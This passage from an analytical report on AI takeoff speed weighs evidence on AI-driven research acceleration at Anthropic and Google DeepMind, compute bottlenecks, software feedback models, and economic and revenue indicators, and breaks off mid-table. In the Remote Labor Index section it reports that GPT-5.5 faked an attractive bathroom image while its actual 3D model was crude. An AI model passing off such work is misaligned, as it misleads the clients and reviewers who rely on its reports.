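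The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the overall pace of progress from uplift. With *s* at one half, and without allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a twelvefold uplift gives a pace of about 2.2 times the old rate. Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5, which came from code output in the second quarter of the year, gives about 1.3. The nearly fivefold difference between these uplift estimates therefore accounts for most of METR's range of plausible values for Anthropic's acceleration. Progress would still have accelerated even if staff were greatly exaggerating their own gains.

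### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people are still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

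The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence against acceleration than it may seem. None of the AI research that Anthropic rated in August reached the fully autonomous level, so a person was involved in all of it, yet METR estimated that progress at the company had roughly doubled. Reviewing a change takes much less time than writing it. The steady index is stronger evidence because it measures the pace of progress directly.

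In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next generation, rather than to AI improving itself without people, as the term usually suggests. The October report describes much the same partial automation.

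Kavukcuoglu's statement and the report can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress at Google DeepMind might have slowed without AI, and AI's help would then be a major factor in keeping the trend straight. The laboratory might also have sped up in the weeks between the two. Incentives might also explain the difference, since a company benefits commercially from an impression that its AI is good at research, while reporting an acceleration in a safety document may bring new obligations.

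The interview also linked AI's help to a faster launch schedule, but more frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that releases four small upgrades instead of one large one may make the same progress over the year. Epoch AI ran some of its tests on daily values, interpolated between releases, to prevent more frequent releases from looking like an acceleration.

### Why the two companies might differ

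AI may have helped Anthropic's researchers more than Google's. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a company with weaker coding agents would gain less from them. A Google DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that Google had not prioritised agentic coding while defending its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). This is one person's account, but it fits the timing of Argon, which reached selected users only at the end of September. If Google's own researchers got a strong agent late, there would have been little time for the effect to show up in an assessment published in October.

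Argon's scores also show that the size of a jump depends on which earlier model it is measured from. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash class, and would look like a dramatic acceleration. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 41, only 12 points below Argon. Part of either gain may reflect Google catching up with competitors.

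The companies' measurements might differ more than their research does. METR's estimates from one company's data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a different choice of benchmarks or baseline at Google could hide a modest acceleration or create the appearance of one. METR's baseline may also exaggerate the change at Anthropic. It runs from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. If progress doubled in speed then and stayed constant, the pace after October 2025 would be about 1.4 times the baseline average, even though nothing changed in October. The one-off jump that came with reasoning models has the opposite effect, because it raises the baseline average. METR named Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth as one reason its estimate might be too high.

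Benchmark tuning could also inflate the estimate. Training models on tasks that resemble the tests raises their scores more than their general ability. Constant tuning raises every model's scores by a similar amount and hardly affects the slope, so tuning can explain an acceleration only if it has increased. METR thought such an increase was possible at Anthropic, and also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated. But the true acceleration could be higher than METR's estimate, for example if AI is closer to automating research than the evidence suggests.

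Insiders and the public disagree partly because of unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no change in the trend. Adding the recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR dated models by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them. Release dates are less reliable because companies can change how long they wait before releasing a model. If a company cut that wait from six months to three over a year, the public would see fifteen months of progress in twelve, and progress would appear 1.25 times as fast as it was. If the company lengthened the wait instead, progress would appear slower than it was.

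All of these explanations probably contribute. The evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is fairly strong, because METR had access to internal data and most of its analyses point the same way. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is weaker, because it depends on a subjective estimate and on data that outsiders can't check. Google's report is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but it is the company's own account, and a similar assessment by outsiders would make it much more informative.

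Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of AI progress would not settle how fast takeoff will be, because that also depends on whether the pace keeps rising. If it stayed at twice the old rate, progress that used to take ten years would take five. If it doubled again every year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, the same progress would take two and a half years. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

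A planner should therefore want the same measurement repeated in 2027, with the same baseline and at more than one company. A figure still close to two would mean AI's help was growing only fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. If the figure had risen to three or four while training compute grew at its usual rate, a takeoff lasting months would be much more plausible.

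## Do computing resources make a sudden jump more or less likely?

If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, computing power will help to determine how far the speed-up can go. Leading companies have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers, so a huge workforce could start within days of the first AI that is good enough at research. But those researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Existing computing power therefore makes a burst of very fast progress more likely, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could end the burst early. The size of the workforce is fairly easy to estimate, but it is much harder to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, and the best data support opposite answers.

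### Hardware that waits for software or permission

A compute overhang can take three forms: hardware that better algorithms could later use more effectively, hardware that accumulates during a pause, and a training cluster that can run a vast number of copies of a model once it has finished training it.

If researchers found a training method ten times as efficient as today's, every company that learned of it could use it on chips it already had. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become about three times as efficient each year. The discovery would therefore bring about two years of progress at once. They also describe an extreme case in which algorithms and hardware limit each other:

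capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising *A* to 100 would increase capability to 10,000, but better algorithms would then have no further effect until the company had more chips. In this model, the largest jump possible from better algorithms alone is the ratio of *T* to *A*, which is a factor of 10 in this example.

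The likelihood of a sudden jump depends heavily on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones, which Josephson considers a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. If researchers can see the value of the best ideas only at large scale, finding each one takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow, and that better data may explain most software progress. In that case, growing hardware contributed more to past gains than the usual estimates imply, and a big jump on existing hardware is less likely.

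A pause in frontier training creates a different kind of overhang. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If governments stopped frontier training runs for two years but let chip production continue, the stock would be about eleven times as large when the pause ended. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold a year, the first new training run could use about a hundred times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. AI would probably be no more advanced than without the pause, but it would get there in one step instead of several, and people couldn't study the models in between. Governments could avoid most of this jump by limiting how quickly training runs grew afterwards. A 90-day pause would be much less of a problem, because the stock of chips would grow by only about a third.

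### From a training cluster to a workforce

Training a model takes about six operations for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token of training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the chips no longer have to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a cluster has trained a model with *N* parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same number of operations could generate three times as many tokens:

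6 × *N* × 15 trillion = 2 × *N* × 45 trillion

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. Over the next 100 days, the cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens, or 450 billion a day. At 10 tokens a second, a person working eight hours a day would use 288,000 tokens daily, so the cluster could do the work of about 1.6 million people, with about 520,000 copies of the model running around the clock and each covering three shifts.

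This calculation optimistically assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models reading the input and generating the output separately to get a better estimate. The calculation also ignores the extra computation needed for long documents and leaves no chips for customers, training or experiments. Above all, it assumes that 288,000 tokens are enough for a day's work. If the AI needed ten times as many, the workforce would shrink to 160,000.

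*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate of the AI workforce on actual use. It puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which implies about 20 million AI workers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so AI workers would far outnumber them even if these estimates were ten times too high.

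If 1.6 million AI researchers joined a company that had 2,000 people, its workforce would grow about 800-fold, but progress would speed up by much less. Researchers duplicate one another's work, some problems have to be solved in order, and equipment has to be shared. Experimental compute per researcher would fall about 800-fold, and the chips running the AI researchers would be unavailable for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

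The workforce would also arrive less suddenly than the calculation suggests, because companies already run weaker AI researchers in large numbers. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for about three hours for every hour its research staff worked. A new model would bring a jump only if it could do important work that earlier models could not.

### When better software produces faster progress

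A common model of research treats the growth rate of software as

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Here *S* is software quality, *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. λ measures how much extra labour helps, so doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *S* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of past software progress that support this, including one that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in 2025. But if AI does the research, a doubling of *S* could let a company run twice as many researchers on the same chips. *L* is then proportional to *S*, and the formula becomes

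growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, the software feedback loop fades. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling then makes progress 31 per cent faster, so the next takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, software would be 512 times as good and improving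 more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The formula predicts infinitely good software after about 19 months, so it must fail before then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models have been tested only on growth of a few per cent a year.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that twice as many researchers would improve software 2.6 times as fast, although larger teams usually waste more effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, don't allow λ to exceed 1. A likely explanation, which Chan and colleagues discuss, is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates count progress that came from chips as an effect of adding researchers. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99 and growth would be almost steady.

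Other errors could make the true value higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, but a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in its model are complements, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. A company with a million AI programmers and nobody able to choose good experiments would gain little from a second million. Software that only becomes more efficient is therefore weaker evidence of a fast takeoff than software that takes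 over the last human tasks. The model deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for experiments among the strongest objections to a takeoff driven by software alone. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One pointed out that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so having many more ideas would not speed up research enormously.

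The simplest way to include experiments is to give compute and labour fixed weights. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times as much compute would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. This implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. A company's spending provides another estimate. If it divides its research budget sensibly and spends twice as much on compute as on staff, one per cent more compute should be worth about twice as much as one per cent more labour.

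Ho and Whitfill's article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives compute a weight of about two thirds. That leaves one third for labour, which divides *r* by about three and brings it below 1. The table applies this to the earlier example. In every row, β is 1.01 and the stock of chips is constant. The last column adds Forethought's median estimate that automation initially speeds up progress by a factor of eight.

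| λ | Reason for this value | Growth rate after nine doublings, compared with the start | Time for nine doublings | Time if progress starts eight times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Average of past estimates | 11 times as fast | 17 months | 2 months |
| 1.00 | Twice the labour at most doubles the pace | 6 per cent slower | 3.5 years | 5 months |
| 0.47 | Compute has two thirds of the weight | 97 per cent slower | 23 years | 3 years |

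The loop in the last row fades, but it could look like a fast takeoff at first. With the eightfold start, the first four doublings would take a little over four months, compared with 18 months at today's pace. The ninth doubling alone would take almost a year. A planner who assumed that *r* < 1 guarantees a slow takeoff could be surprised by a 16-fold improvement in software within half a year.

Fixed weights also assume that labour can always partly replace compute. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments, for example by designing better ones, and the loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If it is exactly 1, the fixed weights apply. If it is below 1, compute caps research however many researchers there are, and the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas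 get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even if compute limits how fast research can go, that limit may be high. If labour and compute start with equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited labour can only double the pace of research. At an elasticity of 0.83, it can make research about 30 times as fast. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration but still allow decades' worth of progress at the old pace within a year or two.

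Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The ratio of compute to staff rose by more than the relative price changed, as expected if companies could easily replace people with chips. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

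They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of the amount of compute. These experiments needed more compute as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help in this version either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion. Frontier models then get larger, and experiments near their scale need as much compute as before.

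Neither number is very reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute, not a third of it. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

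The answer probably depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from small experiments. They can already do this for some purposes, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. Time is a separate constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more however many researchers there are. Companies could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

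*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Slower growth in computing power would then slow AI progress both by limiting training runs and by delaying better algorithms. The assumption also rules out a software feedback loop, because AI labour would have no effect on algorithmic progress. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the assumption is already too strong.

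### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra inferred an uplift of around ten from METR's estimate of a doubled pace. This means that Anthropic's researchers work as if they had about ten days for every calendar day. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for one another. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

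The result depends heavily on Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments have equal weight. If we ignore that ideas get harder to find, making algorithms progress two to three times as fast requires a 3- to 5-fold uplift if labour has two thirds of the weight, and an 8- to 27-fold uplift if it has one third. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported fits equal weights or somewhat more weight on compute, but it comes from an informal poll, which can't determine the weights.

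We can also use METR's estimate to test how severe the bottleneck is. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the weights were equal, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress, so a two- to threefold acceleration would be at or beyond the limit. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of experiments so far, provided that METR's estimate is right and that extra experimental compute caused little of the acceleration. It is weaker evidence about what would happen at ten times the old pace, when the shortage would be worse.

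Keeping up a doubled pace is harder than reaching it. Suppose that research labour, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all used to triple each year, and that labour and compute have equal weights. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast while experimental compute still only triples, labour has to grow 81-fold a year because easy ideas run out faster. If the number of people still triples, AI has to multiply their productivity by another 27 every year just to prevent a slowdown. These are round numbers, but a doubled pace that lasted through 2027 without faster growth in compute would therefore be stronger evidence than the first doubling. If uplift grows faster still, progress accelerates again, and Cotra's naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

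Cunningham and colleagues asked in September whether the loop could already sustain itself without more people or chips. In the past, research effort had to triple to make algorithms three times as efficient. A threefold gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, or increases it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

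Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift. That is 9 per cent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, but was probably getting stronger.

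The newer figure of twelve could change this result. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold uplift corresponds to about eight points at 15 per cent per point, or about four points if labour is only half of research effort. If Anthropic's models gained fewer points than that between the two polls, the loop passed the threshold, at least for a time. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that each point must recently have brought a larger increase in uplift than before. Extending that trend, they expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers between July and December 2027. The trend rests on very little data, and two informal polls with different questions are a poor basis for judging whether the loop passed such a precise threshold.

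A self-sustaining loop could also stop. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, Amdahl's law limits the total saving to half. Some software has a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, nobody can improve it more than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which could look much like the start of a takeoff.

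### Compute indicators to watch

The same reading can mean different things depending on what else is changing, so the table lists readings that would help distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one.

| Indicator | Would point towards a faster takeoff | Would point towards a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Capabilities keep accelerating while growth in compute slows | Capabilities slow down soon after growth in compute does |
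| Division of research compute | AI researchers take a growing share of research spending as they get cheaper | Experiments take a growing share while AI labour is plentiful |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Faster gains at every scale, without more experimental compute | Gains that appear only in the largest training runs |
| Supply of chips and power | Companies keep up the pace of research despite shortages | Shortages delay experiments as well as products |

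Growth in computing power is the easiest indicator to observe. Training compute has been growing faster than the stock of chips, so companies can't sustain that rate for long without giving training a larger share of their chips. Fast growth in compute speeds up AI progress under almost any theory, but it also hides the effect of better software. A slowdown in compute growth would be much more informative, because progress driven purely by a software loop would continue without new chips.

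How companies divide their research compute provides the most direct evidence about bottlenecks. When an input becomes cheaper, companies spend a larger share of their budget on it if it can easily replace other inputs, and a smaller share if it can't. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that coding AI can easily replace other research inputs, although the share probably started very small, and OpenAI's agents had also become able to do more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a tracker that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. Outsiders can use it to follow broad shifts, but they would need the companies' own figures to separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run AI researchers.

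Algorithmic efficiency is closest to the *S* in the feedback formula and is one of the hardest quantities to measure. Estimated gains are around threefold a year for the main stage of training and 3.5-fold to tenfold when later stages are included. Efficiency also appears to have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A planner could mistake a change of method for an acceleration, so comparisons over time should use the same method and model size.

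Limits on chips and power slow the hardware route to takeoff, but they could hardly stop a software loop that needed few experiments. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would affect future capacity but leave in place the chips that could already run millions of AI researchers. They would be a good reason to expect a slower takeoff only if experiments proved hard to replace.

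Companies could find that out directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers increasingly answered that twice the researchers would hardly help, a software-only takeoff would look less likely. METR's experience with self-reports is a reason to treat the answers cautiously, but asking every few months would help to fill the largest gap in the evidence, even if the answers were rough.

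## What do adoption and economic figures say about takeoff?

Figures on how many businesses use AI and how fast output is growing are public, unlike how well AI researchers would replace experiments, which outsiders can't check. In late 2026, the public figures showed enormous spending on AI and widespread but mostly shallow use, with little effect on productivity or wages. Takeoff had not begun as Christiano measures it, by the growth of world output. These figures are weak evidence about takeoff speed as Bostrom measures it, by the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, because most economic figures would look much the same shortly before a fast takeoff as before a slow one.

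### Why slow adoption might limit takeoff

A new technology changes the economy only when organisations change how they work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) gives the example of factories built around one large engine that drove all the machinery through belts. Electric power made better factories possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign theirs. In the United States, this redesign sped up only after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first commercial power stations opened.

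Even companies that adopt a technology early may see little gain in measured productivity at first. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, explains this with the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts AI has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. Official statistics count the hours this takes but mostly miss the know-how it creates, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises.

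Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he also expects AGI to arrive only after people have used AI extensively in the real world. An AI that handles insurance claims, for example, might become reliable only by working through thousands of unusual cases. If so, slow adoption would hold back AI's abilities as well as its effects, and adoption, productivity and wages would be the right measures of takeoff however takeoff is defined. The same commenter recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change this view.

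### Why a takeoff could start without customers

AI companies can use their own models without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. An AI researcher gets feedback from running code and experiments inside the company. So the argument from slow adoption is strong for work like running a hospital, which AI can hardly learn without being used there, but much weaker for AI research.

On Cotra's fast view, physical technology hardly improves while AI research is taking off. On the slow view, physical signs such as automated chip factories appear before AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists.

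National accounts would miss almost all of the early part of a fast takeoff, because they generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If AI companies spent $10 billion a year on research staff and AI made those staff ten times as productive, measured output would rise only when the companies sold something better. The figures would also arrive late. The United States publishes each quarter's productivity figures more than a month after the quarter ends, so if a takeoff began in January and lasted nine months, planners would see only two quarterly figures covering it before it ended.

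### How many people use AI, and how much

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent, or about 30 per cent of those users, used it daily. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

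In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is higher than the share of businesses that use AI at all in the Census Bureau's survey, so the two surveys must cover very different companies. Each is better for tracking a trend than for measuring how widely businesses use AI.

These figures fit a slow spread of AI through the economy. They are weak evidence about the pace of AI research, because the few frontier AI companies barely affect national averages.

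### Output, productivity and wages

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how the data-centre boom had affected gross domestic product (GDP). By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that, and imports don't add to American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

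Both numbers measure the effect of spending money on AI, not of AI doing useful work. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year, which a planner could mistake for the end of AI progress. A planner could just as easily mistake growth from the spending for growth from AI's work. Some people who expect no takeoff think AI might add half a percentage point to yearly growth, about the size of the boom's whole effect so far, so a planner could not tell the two apart from a single good year.

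Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to recent productivity growth. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports one expert's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

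The labour market shows even less sign of takeoff. US unemployment fell to 4.03 per cent in November, the lowest since January 2025, and wages grew at an annualised rate of 3.65 per cent over three months (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Carollo and colleagues found some evidence that AI was affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, effects that national averages would hide.

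Physical signs of a slow takeoff are mixed. Investment in data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, but spending on building American factories fell by 22 per cent over the past year. New factories for AI hardware could be being built abroad, since most of the equipment comes from there.

### Freelance work that AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients have paid people to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. According to Scale Labs, which helped create the index, three people judge each result, and the majority decides whether it meets the professional standard. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work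 meets this standard.

That rate has risen quickly. The best AI agent managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

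Part of the increase came from giving the agents more time, tools and feedback. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer agents got up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, roughly a quarter of what the average client had paid. These changes make it harder to tell from the score how much the models themselves improved, though the score is now a better measure of what a company could do with them.

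Scores also depend on the judge. In a Center for AI Safety trial, an AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, and a judge would have to open the model to notice. Scores are therefore comparable over time only if people keep judging the projects.

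The index also covers some of what METR's task horizons leave out. On these projects, AI does no worse on work that takes people longer. Fable 5 could finish some work in minutes that takes people hours, but it still could not do some jobs that people finish quickly, such as transcribing music. A rise across all 23 fields would therefore be better evidence of general ability than a longer horizon in software.

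However, the index measures what AI can do, not what clients have bought. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of the freelance market with the platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Economic effects lag behind test scores partly because work that AI gets mostly right can still need a person. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65 per cent on average on Epoch AI's own tasks, but someone would have to find and fix the rest.

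### Revenue as a test case

Revenue is Todd's favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A customer who pays more for AI is probably getting more useful work from it, and the developer spends the money on chips for the next model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI will automate coding.

Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no company's own growth speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows threefold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, then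 181, then 1,243, so its annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.9-fold.

In spring, Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after catching up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). But its quarterly growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent, a rate that would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a full year. Revenue also grew by less in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

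On Todd's test, this favours the old trend over an acceleration. But revenue growth slowed in the same months that METR was finding that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in pace. At least one of these measures is therefore a poor guide to the other, and there are good reasons to doubt revenue. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor, and if a company cuts prices by a third and customers use 50% more, its revenue doesn't change. A fast takeoff could also slow revenue growth, because a company would move scarce chips from customers to research if AI researchers became valuable enough.

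The price of renting chips is a useful check, because buyers bid for the same chips whether they want them for customers or for research. Todd notes that the price of computing power used to fall by about 30 per cent each year, but rose by 30 per cent over four months in early 2026. An H100, a common AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, whereas American white-collar work costs about $50 an hour. If AI could replace those workers, companies would pay much more for chips. But a shortage of memory or electricity would also raise the price, so this signal needs checking against supply.

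### What each figure could reveal, and when

In this table, a fast takeoff means AI research goes from human level to far beyond it within about a year, and a slow one takes many years. The readings and delays are judgements.

| Figure | Would favour a slow takeoff | Would favour a fast takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
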